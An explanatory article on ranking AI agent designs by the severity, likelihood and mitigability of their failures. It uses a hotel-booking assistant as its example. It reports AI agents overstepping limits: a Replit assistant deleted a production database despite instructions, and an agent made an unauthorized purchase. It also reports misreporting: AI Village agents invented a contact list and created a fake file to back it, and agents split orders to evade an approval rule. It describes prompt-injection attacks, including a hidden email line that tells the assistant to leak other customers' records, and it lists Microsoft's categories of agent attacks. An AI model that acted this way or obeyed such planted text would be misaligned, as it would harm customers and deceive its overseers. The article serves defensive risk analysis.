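# Comparing AI agent architectures by the severity, likelihood and mitigability of their failures

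## What is being compared: agent designs, failure modes and risk

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mailbox, a database or a web browser. An agent's architecture, or design, is how its models, tools, memory and permissions fit together and how information and control pass between them. Developers can build the same agent with different architectures, and each has its own characteristic failures. Comparing architectures by risk means estimating how much harm each one's failures would do, how often they would happen and how hard they would be to prevent or contain. Most of the method comes from reliability engineers, who developed it for aircraft and weapons long before language models existed.

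A travel company might want an assistant that reads customers' emails and changes their bookings. Its engineers could give one model all the tools, or have a coordinating agent assign the work to specialist agents. They could also separate the part that reads emails from the part that changes bookings, so that nothing a stranger writes reaches the booking system directly. The three designs may perform about equally well on routine requests. Their differences become clear when a model misreads a date or somebody sends an email written to mislead the assistant.

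### Four designs and one email

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an agent as a language model plus the software around it: tools, a memory that keeps context, and code that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in a loop. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) defines that loop formally. At each step the system receives an observation, which captures only part of the true state of its surroundings, and adds it to memory. The model plans from the memory and the observation, the system acts on the plan, and the result feeds into the next step. For the booking assistant, the first observation is an email and the next may be a database record. Whatever the email contains therefore becomes part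 of what the model plans from.

Suppose a customer writes to move a hotel stay from Friday to Saturday and asks for confirmation.

In the single-agent design, one model runs one loop with direct access to every tool. It reads the email, looks up the booking, checks that Saturday is free, changes the date and writes the confirmation. Reid and colleagues give travel booking and email triage as typical uses. This design has no handoffs where details could get lost, but the model's mistakes can go straight into the booking system unless the company adds an outside check.

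An orchestrator design puts a central agent in charge. The orchestrator passes the email to a reading specialist, which reports what the customer wants. It then has a booking specialist move the reservation and a third agent draft the reply, and checks the result before sending it. The specialists usually see only their own part of the job. According to Reid and colleagues, the design's weakness is that if the orchestrator splits the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error reaches every agent downstream. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise warn that the coordinator can become a single point of failure.

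A peer design has no agent in charge. The mail agent tells the booking agent that a customer wants Saturday, the booking agent asks a payments agent about the price difference, and the mail agent sends the confirmation once both have answered. The travel company has not proposed this design, but a general comparison should include it because firms can end up with it without planning to. Reid and colleagues describe departments such as HR, finance and IT each deploying their own agent, which then has to coordinate with the others. They distinguish this from a "swarm" of agents that share one goal. A dense network of peers offers redundancy, but Pan and colleagues point out that it can also reinforce a false consensus.

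The privilege-separated design divides permissions between components. One model reads the email but has no tools, and it can output only a short form with a booking reference and a requested date. Ordinary code checks that the reference belongs to the sender and that the date is real. A separate component, which never receives the email's text, then makes the change and fills in a template for the reply. The customer still gets Saturday, but a customer who asks whether her sister can have the room instead probably gets a human, because the form has no field for that. Pan and colleagues recommend a related control, an independent gate that checks every proposed action against what the task authorizes and that the agent cannot disable. A company can add such a gate to any of the designs. Separation goes further by keeping the untrusted text away from the component that acts.

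The labels overlap because "single-agent", "orchestrator" and "peer" describe who communicates with whom, while "privilege-separated" describes what each part is allowed to do. Arunkumar and colleagues use "star" and "mesh" for roughly the orchestrator and peer designs. An orchestrator design is also privilege-separated if its reading specialist has no tools and passes on only a form. Two systems with the same diagram can therefore carry quite different risks, so comparing them requires listing the tools and permissions of every part.

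### Cause, failure mode and effect

Privilege separation exists mainly to contain prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in what an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a web page, a document, a tool's output or, as here, an email. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

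An email to the travel company might end with a line in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to look up the week's other bookings and put the names and phone numbers in its reply. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but a model that receives the raw text would. In the single-agent design, the model that reads the line also has access to the database. In the orchestrator design, the reading specialist has no such access, but it may report the instruction as part of what the customer wants, and the booking specialist then receives it as a legitimate subtask. A peer design has more handoffs where this can happen. This is why Pan and colleagues want systems to check every consequential action against the original authorization, not against permissions as summarised in earlier handoffs. In the privilege-separated design, the form has no field for the request. This limits what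 a fooled reader can do, but the reader is no harder to fool, so the attacker might still get a false date into the form.

If the attack succeeds, an analysis should separate the cause (the planted instruction), the failure mode (the unauthorized database query) and the effect (the disclosure of customer records). People will call the whole episode "a prompt injection" or "a data leak", which is fine in conversation but not precise enough for an analysis.

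The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually cited as MIL-STD-1629A, defines a failure's cause as the process or defect that initiates it, its mode as the way it is observed, and its effect as the consequence for an item's operation, function or status. It also traces effects upward through the system. In the travel company's case, the local effect is that the booking tool returns records the sender has no right to see. At the next level up, those records appear in a draft reply, and the end effect is that a stranger has them.

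Mixing up cause, failure mode and effect distorts a comparison. An analyst who lists "prompt injection", "unauthorized query" and "data leak" as separate failures has counted one incident three times. The same failure mode can also have different causes. An unauthorized query can happen without an attacker, and Pan and colleagues trace unsafe actions to ambiguous procedures, excess permissions and mistaken targets. A planted instruction can lead to a cancelled booking as well as a stolen record. Safeguards also differ in which of the three they act on. A filter on incoming mail acts on the cause. Database credentials that open only the sender's own booking prevent the failure mode whatever its cause, and a scan of outgoing mail can stop the effect after the query has run.

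The failure mode an analyst records also depends on the level of the system being examined. An analyst examining only the model would record that it followed the wrong instruction, while one examining the whole assistant would record that it ran the query. The Department of Defense calls these levels indenture levels and requires analysts to set them in advance. A comparison of designs has to stay at the level of the whole assistant because that is the only level all the candidates share. A single-agent design, for example, has no coordinator that could fail.

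### Risk as three questions

A failure mode is not yet a risk, because it comes with no indication of how often it happens or how much it matters. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each scenario gets one line with three entries, and the risk is the complete set of lines:

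R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. One line for the booking assistant would name the unauthorized query, give its chance per year or per thousand emails, and state how many customers' records get out. The damage need not be a single quantity. Money, injuries and reputation can each have their own measure. The scenarios should not overlap, or the same event will appear on more than one line.

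The list of scenarios is never complete, as critics of reactor safety studies had stressed. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line for all the scenarios nobody had thought of. Analysts estimate its probability from evidence, as they do for any other line, and that evidence includes the fact that no such event has occurred so far. Agents have a short operating record, so this evidence is thin and the extra line deserves more than a token probability. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) later added a line at the top for the scenario in which everything goes as planned, and advised analysts to write it first. This advice is useful for the travel company because a design meant to handle every request has a different job from one meant to send unusual requests to a human.

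Many people shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". A one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million both multiply out to $1,000, yet a small firm might easily absorb the first loss and close after the second. Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a curve instead, which gives the probability of suffering at least each amount of damage. Since nobody knows the probabilities exactly, a full statement of the risk is a family of such curves, each labelled with the analyst's confidence that the true curve lies below it.

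Having the three answers does not settle which design to build. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered ISO 31000, covers the rest of the process too. ISO treats identifying, analysing and evaluating risks as distinct activities, with treatment after them, and Reid and colleagues attach a question to each of the first three. Identification asks what could happen, and produces the list of failure modes. Analysis asks what one can measure about likelihood and impact; the travel company might send each design a few hundred hostile test emails and count the unauthorized queries. Evaluation asks whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. (AI researchers use "evaluation" for something else, the testing of a model's performance, which in ISO's terms is part of analysis.)

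Reid and colleagues stop before evaluation and leave severity out of their analysis, because both depend on the particular deployment. This limits what published research can contribute. An outside laboratory can measure how often a design follows planted instructions, but it cannot tell the travel company how much harm a leaked phone list would cause or how much of that harm the company is prepared to accept.

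### From ranking failures to choosing a design

The usual tool for listing and ranking failures is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. For each way a system can fail, the analyst records the effects, causes and existing controls, then ranks the failures. Formal versions appeared in aerospace in the early 1960s, and the Society of Automotive Engineers published a procedure for the industry in 1967. A military standard for ships followed in 1974, and the Department of Defense replaced it in 1980 with MIL-STD-1629A, which applied to military systems and equipment generally. MIL-STD-1629A recommends doing the analysis early, while the design can still change. Its foreword acknowledges that the main complaint about the method was how little it had improved designs, largely because analysts delivered it too late and worked apart from the designers.

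MIL-STD-1629A excluded software, and the department withdrew it in 1998. The international standard IEC 60812, published in Britain as BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes and human action in any combination. Pan and colleagues have since adapted FMEA for AI systems, with rows for poisoned memory, unsafe actions and information lost between agents. The method therefore applies fairly easily to the booking assistant.

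FMEA's purpose carries over less easily. It mainly ranks the failures within one design so that engineers know what to fix first. Although the Department of Defense did ask for interim reports comparing alternative designs at each design review, ranking the failures within each design does not show which design to build.

To compare designs, the company needs a common list of failure modes. If one analyst finds twelve failure modes in the single-agent design and another finds thirty in the orchestrator design, the second design may be worse, or the second analyst may have been more thorough. The company has to assess every design against the same list, including the failures that a design makes impossible.

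The designs also need to be compared on a common unit of use, such as failures per email. An orchestrator design may call a model five times for an email that the single agent handles in two calls, so counting failures per model call would make the orchestrator look more reliable than it is. The same issue affects comparisons of self-driving cars. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions on which cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently once the counts were adjusted for miles driven.

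Finally, comparing designs requires a total risk for each one. Familiar scoring methods, such as the risk priority number and the risk matrix, rank the entries in a single list, but adding up their scores does not give the risk of a whole system. Kaplan and Garrick were wary even of sounder totals. The risk curves for two designs can cross, with one design more prone to small losses and the other to large ones, so that neither is clearly riskier. Reducing each curve to a single number makes the designs comparable but loses a lot of information. Kaplan and Garrick wondered whether it might be better to show the curves side by side, state how much more the preferred design costs, and ask whoever is paying whether the difference is worth it.

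## Setting up a fair comparison and listing the failure modes

Two teams could assess the same designs for the travel company and recommend different ones because one team tested with a better model or wrote a longer list of failures. Working in a fixed order prevents much of this. The engineers first decide what all the designs will share, then diagram how data moves through each one, and then write a single list of failure modes for all of them, with every entry at the same level of detail.

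### What every design should share

The shared conditions are the task, the model, the data, the permissions, the volume of use, the attacker and the budget. For the booking assistant, the task might be to change or cancel existing hotel bookings by email, with a rule for which requests may go to a human. Every design works from the same emails and a copy of the same database. The volume might be 100,000 emails a year, with stated shares of routine, unusual and hostile ones, because a test without unusual emails won't show which designs handle them badly.

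When two agent designs run on different models, an improvement due to the model can easily be mistaken for one due to the design. Suppose the company's current single agent, running on last year's model, makes a wrong change in 20 of every 1,000 emails. The engineers build an orchestrator on a newer model, count 12 wrong changes per 1,000, and conclude that the orchestrator design removed 40% of the errors. They then run the single agent on the newer model and count 9. The newer model accounts for the whole improvement, and the orchestrator makes three more errors per 1,000 emails than the single agent on the same model. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues call the choice of model critical to a system's behaviour, but they don't use it to define their design types, because a single agent with a new model is still a single agent.

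Some designs are built to take advantage of differences between models, for instance by running cheap models as specialists under an expensive orchestrator. The company can run two comparisons for these designs and report them separately. The first uses one model in every role, to isolate what the architecture contributes. The second gives each design the same total budget and lets its builders decide how to spend it, which is closer to the company's actual buying decision.

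That budget covers model calls, engineering time and the staff who handle whatever the assistant passes on. If the privilege-separated design passes on 5% of emails, staff receive 5,000 a year, which takes 500 hours at six minutes each. Engineering time includes tuning, because a single agent whose prompts the company has refined for a year may well beat a week-old alternative for reasons that have little to do with architecture.

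Permissions are harder to hold constant, because dividing them up is part of what a design does. The company can still let the assistant as a whole do the same things in every design, such as read the sender's booking, change it, charge the card on file and send a reply, and leave each design to divide that authority. Suppose the engineers test the single agent with credentials that open the entire database, and the orchestrator's booking specialist with credentials that open only the sender's booking. The orchestrator will look far safer against stolen records, but the difference comes from the narrower credentials, which the single agent could have had too. A safeguard that fits every design should go to all of them or to none. A design should get credit only for safeguards that depend on it, such as keeping the email's text away from the component that acts.

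Holding the attacker constant means giving each design an opponent with the same access, knowledge and time, not sending each one the same hostile emails. An email written to fool the single agent will probably fail against the privilege-separated design, but an attacker who knew about the form would try to get a false date into it. It is safer to assume the attacker knows. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reports that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first extracting details of how the system worked, often just by asking the agent.

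Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability covers only the exact configuration tested, so anyone who changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow has to record the change and retest the parts it affects. They also warn that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software that runs the agent and the judge that scores it. An agent may therefore rank higher only because it suits the chosen tasks.

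### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

Once the conditions are settled, the engineers draw a diagram of each design. Boxes represent models, tools, data stores and people, and arrows represent anything that passes between them. The engineers label each arrow with what passes along it, who could have written or altered it, and what the receiving part can do with it. A trust boundary lies wherever material from a less trusted source reaches a part with more authority.

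In the orchestrator drawing, it is easy to miss the boundary where the reading specialist's report becomes an instruction to the booking specialist. By then, a stranger's words look like an internal message. The peer drawing has the most links. Ten peers that can all message one another have 45 links, or n(n − 1)/2 for n agents, while an orchestrator with nine specialists needs only nine.

The drawing of the privilege-separated design may reveal a path for untrusted text that the designers forgot. Hotel bookings usually have a notes field where customers write special requests. If the component that changes bookings is a language model and loads the whole record, it reads a stranger's text even though it never receives the email. The engineers then have to withhold the notes field from that component or stop relying on the separation.

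The arrows in a drawing of an architecture should cover more than messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including files that both can read and write. It describes an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When an agent running Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a plausible name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans told them repeatedly that it did not exist. A drawing that showed only messages would have left out the shared folder, where the empty file kept misleading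 agents.

Reid and colleagues point out in the same report that a customer may send an AI agent to deal with a company's assistant. The supposedly single-agent assistant is then part of a multi-agent system, and the company does not govern the other agent. The engineers should label the sender in the drawing "person or agent" and consider what happens when replies arrive within seconds, at any hour.

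### Three sources for the list

Three published catalogues together cover most of what the booking assistant's engineers need to consider, though no published catalogue fits the assistant exactly. The broadest is Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, from April 2025. Microsoft compiled it from attacks on its own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, in which a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that only agents can have from older ones, such as bias and hallucination, that matter more once a model can act.

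Much of that first version was forecast. Version 2, in June 2026, drew on twelve months of attacks on deployed systems, which according to Microsoft confirmed some predictions, falsified others and turned up failures that nobody had anticipated. It added seven modes:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: a plug-in, prompt template or tool from an outside supplier carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any change to program code.
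- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the job quietly redirect the agent to a different end.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have, and the orchestrator does not check.
- Visual attack on a computer-use agent: an agent that works through a screen follows instructions hidden in what it sees, such as text too small for a person to read.
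- Session context contamination: an attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases later steps, with no single step odd enough to trigger a safeguard.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol. One malicious server can, for example, override the behaviour of trusted ones.
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules that trigger human approval.

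Microsoft recommends asking whether each failure mode can occur in a given system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. Of the additions, inter-agent trust escalation applies to the booking assistant only if it uses more than one agent, and the visual attack only if it works through a screen. Whether the other five apply depends more on which tools the company buys and how long its sessions last than on the architecture. They belong on the list, but the designs will differ mainly in how likely each one is and how far it progresses.

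The guide that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Gradient Institute (2025) describes six failures between agents and rates how exposed four kinds of system are to each. The swarm and the departmental agents are the two kinds of peer design described earlier.

| Failure mode | What happens | Single agent | Orchestrator | Swarm | Departmental agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes another's accepted input | High | High | High | High |
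| Inter-agent communication failure | Agents omit, garble or misread messages | None marked | High | High | High |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | None marked | High | High | High |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a claim instead of checking it | None marked | Some | High | High |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what the others know or will do | None marked | Some | High | High |
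| Mixed-motive dynamics | Agents pursuing their own targets leave the organisation worse off | None marked | Some | Some | High |

Mixed-motive dynamics are the least familiar of these. In the guide's invented example, a retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in inventory. The cash agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts.

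The table doesn't show that a single agent is the safest choice. The single-agent column is nearly empty because Reid and colleagues set out to list failures of interaction, and a lone agent has no other agents to interact with. They stress that every multi-agent system also inherits the failures of single agents, and they mention that voting among several agents can sometimes correct one agent's mistake, a benefit that a table of failures leaves out. The one "High" in the single-agent column presumably refers to an early mistake feeding the later steps of the same loop, since the guide defines a cascade as an error passed between agents. All the marks are judgements about where to look for failures, not measured rates. Because the guide leaves severity aside, high exposure could still mean a long run of trivial errors. The table also has no column for a privilege-separated design.

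Pan and colleagues group failures by where they arise. Component failures occur in a model, a data source or infrastructure, such as when the model misreads a date. Operational-loop failures occur in the cycle of reading, planning and acting, even though the individual outputs look plausible. For example, the agent may rely on an outdated memory, skip a check or retry without limit. Conduct failures are actions that exceed the agent's authority or breach requirements such as privacy and honesty. Network and governance failures come from the connections between agents or from the oversight around them, such as when repeated summaries drop a crucial detail.

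These four levels are most useful for finding causes, because a severe incident can involve all of them. Suppose a hidden line in an email leads to a leak. The model treated the text as an instruction, the loop ran a query without checking it, the query exceeded the sender's access rights, and nobody was monitoring outgoing mail. The engineers can look for causes at all four levels, but they list the leak as a single failure.

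### One list at one level of detail

Merging the three catalogues would produce a bad list, because they mix causes, failure modes and effects. Microsoft's supply chain compromise is a cause, for example, while goal hijacking is closer to a failure mode. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about software that monitors agents, criticises flat lists that put prompt injection beside unauthorized access. It instead classifies each risk by its source, its failure mode and the harm it does. These categories are hard to apply consistently. The paper's introduction treats unauthorized access as a harm, but its next section treats it as a form of agent behaviour.

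The engineers can avoid most of this by writing each entry as something the whole assistant visibly does wrong, and recording the routes to it separately for each design. The start of the booking assistant's list might look like this:

| What the assistant does wrong | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peer | Privilege-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a change the customer did not ask for | Model misreads the email | Same, or a handoff loses a detail | Same, or peers agree on a wrong reading | Reader puts a wrong date in the form |
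| Discloses another customer's records | Model follows a planted instruction | Instruction travels on as a subtask | Any peer may pass the instruction on | Cannot, if credentials and reply template cover only the sender's booking |
| Confirms a change it has not made | Model overlooks a tool error | Specialist's report omits the error | Mail agent replies before the others finish | Cannot, if the template requires a receipt from the database |
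| Leaves a valid request undone | Model stops too early | Orchestrator assigns it to nobody | Each peer waits for another | Form has no field for it and the handover to staff fails |
| Keeps running without finishing | Model repeats a failing tool call | Orchestrator reissues the same subtask | Peers keep messaging each other | Cannot, if each part gets one attempt per email |

Most of the failures the Gradient Institute describes now appear as routes to an outcome rather than as separate rows. The single agent has no handoffs, so it can't fail by several of these routes, but it can still reach all five outcomes. Each "cannot" has its condition beside it, because it holds only as long as the code and credentials enforce it. If a programmer later lets staff add free text to the reply template, the entry for disclosure has to change. The engineers should also fill in every cell, with "not examined"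 if necessary, because a blank could mean either that a failure is impossible or that nobody has looked for it.

The evaluator must also decide how finely to divide the rows. Suppose that in a year one design makes 500 unwanted changes at a cost of $60 each, discloses records four times at $5,000 each, and sends 100 false confirmations at $100 each. Its expected loss, the sum over all failure modes of likelihood times severity, is $30,000 + $20,000 + $10,000 = $60,000 a year. The three entries average $20,000, and unwanted changes rank first.

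Another analyst splits the unwanted changes into five entries: 200 wrong dates, 100 wrong guest names, 80 wrong room types, 70 wrong numbers of guests and 50 wrong hotels. At $60 each, these cost $12,000, $6,000, $4,800, $4,200 and $3,000. The list now has seven entries, their average has fallen to about $8,600, and disclosure is now at the top. If the company fixes every failure mode that costs more than $15,000 a year, it would no longer fix the unwanted changes, although together they still cost $30,000. The assistant has not changed, and its expected loss is still $60,000.

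The total survives because splitting a mode only rearranges a sum. If a mode happens λ times a year with an average loss of x, and its parts happen λⱼ times with losses xⱼ, then

λx = Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ

provided that the parts cover the whole mode and do not overlap. An email that produces both a wrong date and a wrong hotel must go into one entry or the other, or the analyst will count its loss twice. This is a good reason to compare designs by their totals and to distrust any argument that starts from the number of failure modes. Even published counts move around. Reid and colleagues listed monoculture and conformity bias as two failure modes in 2025. Reid and colleagues reclassified both in 2026 as risk factors, conditions that make failures more likely, and listed the false consensus they can produce as a failure mode. The systems they were describing had not become safer in the meantime.

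A workable rule is to split a failure mode when its parts differ clearly in severity or in what would prevent them, and to make the same split for every design. For example, if booking the wrong hotel costs $400 to put right and booking the wrong room type costs $20, a single entry with an average loss hides the one worth preventing.

### Familiar designs and new ones

Suppose the travel company has run its single agent for a year and has logs, complaints and a long list of incidents. The privilege-separated design is still only a plan, and its list is short because nobody has run it. Comparing the two lists directly would be unfair, because only the first reflects how a design behaves in use.

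Microsoft's revision suggests how much a list written in advance can miss. The company had a specialist team, outside interviews and its own earlier attacks to draw on, but it still needed seven new categories a year later, and some of its predictions had been wrong. Experience is limited at other companies too. Reid and colleagues (2026) talked to a selection of them and found that many had several agents, but few had deliberately connected them to work together, apart from coding tools that hand subtasks to worker agents. Knowledge of how orchestrator and peer designs fail therefore comes largely from coding and controlled experiments, while single agents have a longer record of ordinary use.

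The bias can also favour the existing design. Staff who have lived with it for a year may stop noticing its faults, or accept them as normal, while they examine a new design for every conceivable flaw. Either way, the engineers should note beside each entry whether it came from their own logs, a test, somebody else's incident or only reasoning about the diagram. They should also spend equal time examining each design, and ask the people who favour one to look for faults in another.

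If two teams search separately, the company can estimate how many failure modes both have missed, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. It estimates the true total by multiplying the number of modes one team found by the number the other found, then dividing by the number that both found. Suppose that for the single agent one team finds 12 modes and the other 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14 different modes, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about 1 is missing. For the new design the teams find 9 and 8, with only 3 in common. They have again found 14 different modes, but the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 3 = 24, so about 10 are missing. With counts this small the estimate is rough, and it tends to be too low because both teams notice the obvious failures and overlook the obscure ones.

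The remaining unknowns go into the line that Kaplan and Garrick added for scenarios nobody had thought of. A new design should have a larger entry there, but the entry should shrink as evidence comes in. If the penalty for novelty were permanent, the company would never replace anything, so a trial on a small share of low-value bookings is usually better than increasing the estimate for unknown failures.

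### Looking for missing modes

The engineers can start with the drawings. For every arrow, they ask what would happen if the material arrived late, twice, incomplete, out of order or from an unexpected sender, or did not arrive at all. For example, they might ask what the mail agent does if the payments agent's answer arrives after the confirmation has gone out. Chemical engineers use similar lists of words to check plant diagrams. The questions are dull, but they are good at finding faults in connections that everyone assumes are fine.

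The classifications in *AgentDoG* can serve the same purpose. The paper names eight specific sources of risk, from malicious users to corrupted tool feedback, and eleven kinds of failure, from over-privileged actions to wasteful execution. Crossing them gives a grid of 88 combinations. Many make no sense for a booking assistant, but any that do make sense and have no entry yet are candidates for the list. Pan and colleagues' levels provide a coarser check. If every cause on the list is a model error, nobody has looked at the loop, the permissions or the oversight. Engineers can also start from an outcome they want to prevent and work backwards, as in an attack tree.

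Looking for failures on paper can miss some, so the engineers also need to run each design and try to break it. Ordinary test emails may rarely create the conditions that cause failures. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which means running many more tasks through the system, giving it deliberately faulty or hostile inputs, and causing faults in its surroundings, such as a tool that times out or returns data in a new format. The tests have to cover whole tasks, from the first email to the final reply. Microsoft warns that testing the model alone will not reveal inter-agent trust escalation or session context contamination, because both develop over several steps.

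Reports of other companies' incidents are also useful, but only for learning what can happen. Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes but not to estimate failure rates, because the reports seldom include how much the system was used before it failed.

When a failure mode is found in one design, whatever the source, the engineers add it as a row for every design. If testers find that the orchestrator confirms a cancellation after the hotel has refused it, the engineers have to test the same refusal on the single agent, the peers and the privilege-separated design before comparing them.

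## Rating severity

Each failure mode on the list now needs an estimate of how much harm it does when it happens. A success rate does not provide this, because two agents can succeed equally often and still differ in how much harm their failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), describes two imaginary agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

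### Severity belongs to the effect

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out a generic FMEA procedure in which the analyst rates severity by a failure's effect, and separately scores how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. Severity is tied to the effect because the same mistake can do different amounts of harm. If a model calls a tool with the wrong booking reference, it wastes a second or two when the tool can only look up bookings, but a family may lose its hotel when the tool can cancel them. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to faulty reasoning, where the severity of a bad step that authorizes an action depends on what that action does.

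Raters need to follow each failure through to its end effect. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of an office assistant with 24 tools and automatically gives the 14 read-only tools the lowest severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, likewise treats reversibility as irrelevant to reading. This makes sense for the tool call alone, because a query changes nothing, but nobody can take customer records back from a stranger's inbox. The travel company should therefore rate the disclosure that the query led to.

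### A scale with anchors

Security tests of agents usually record only whether an attack succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley objects that this puts an agent that saved an attacker's note in a private file on a par with one that gave an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. The proposed alternative has seven levels:

- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: a harmful attempt that a control blocked
- L2: a reversible action that affects only the user
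- L3: an irreversible action that affects only the user
- L4: an effect on another person, an outside address or shared data
- L5: an expansion of somebody's access or privileges
- L6: a chain of harmful actions that become more severe

In one test, removing dangerous tools from an agent running on GPT-4o mini cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%. However, one agent that could no longer send email passed the information on by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark counted this attack as stopped because it checks for an email, but the attack rated L4 on the severity scale. Another defence, which marks off untrusted text, lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. That increase is too small to rule out chance, but a success rate would not have shown it.

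These levels take no account of quantity. Emailing ten thousand customer records to a stranger is L4, while sharing one harmless file with him is L5. To compare designs, the travel company also needs to know how much each failure costs and how many people it affects. A scale for the booking assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

| Level | Total cost | People affected | Reversibility | Recovery time | Example |
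|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About $10 | One, slightly | Complete | Minutes | Wrong room type, corrected before arrival |
| 2 | About $100 | One, noticeably | Complete, for a fee | An hour | Stay moved to the wrong date |
| 3 | About $1,000 | One badly, or ten slightly | Money back, but not the lost time | A day | Family arrives to find it has no room |
| 4 | About $10,000 | A hundred | Partial | A week | A hundred customers' phone numbers reach a stranger |
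| 5 | About $100,000 | A thousand | Mostly permanent | A month | A week of bookings lost for good |
| 6 | About $1 million | Ten thousand or more | Permanent | A year or more | Whole customer database published |

An effect gets the highest severity level it reaches in any column. The cost should include what customers lose as well as what the company pays. Otherwise, a failure that ruins a holiday but doesn't lead to a refund will seem to cost little.

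Documented incidents are useful reference points for rating severity, and Rabanser and colleagues mention two from 2025. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorized purchase without its user's confirmation. If the order was small and the shop would refund it, the failure is level 1 or 2. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The travel company might rate the same accident at level 5 if its newest backup were a week old, but at level 3 if staff could restore last night's copy by lunchtime.

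Reversibility is often hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted reversibility labels for 536 agent tools. Their labels differed from the tools' own annotations for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, about a quarter. Their experiments with files, databases and web browsers also showed that recovery depends on what the system saved before an action and what has changed since. For example, the travel company can move a stay back from Saturday to Friday only if the hotel hasn't sold the Friday room to somebody else.

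A scale also has to suit the decision. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI's risks to society on a five-level scale. The top level means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Financial losses under $1 million fall below the middle level, so the scale would hardly distinguish one booking assistant from another. Saeri and colleagues also warn that anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Their scale puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, although its severity may be closer to that of 100 million deaths. The travel company faces a smaller version of this problem in equating a hundred leaked phone numbers with $10,000. It can ask its managers whether they would spend about that much to prevent the leak, and change the anchor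 if they clearly wouldn't.

### Why each step should mean ten times more harm

On the booking assistant's scale, level L stands for about 10ᴸ dollars of harm, so each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is similar. *INES*, a leaflet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that severity increases about tenfold with each of the scale's seven levels. However, Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* notes that only some of the quantitative criteria are logarithmic, and advises against treating the levels as fixed multiples.

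Plain labels such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe" only put failures in order. Numbering the labels from 1 to 5 adds no information, because they don't justify treating the distances between levels as equal. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) makes this point about a 0–5 scale.

Suppose two designs each fail 50 times a year. All of design A's failures are at level 2, while design B has 45 at level 1 and five at level 4. If an analyst adds up the level numbers, design A scores 50 × 2 = 100 and design B scores 45 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 65, so design B looks better. But if a level 1 failure costs $10 and each level stands for ten times the harm of the one below, design A costs 50 × $100 = $5,000 a year and design B costs 45 × $10 + 5 × $10,000 = $50,450, about ten times as much.

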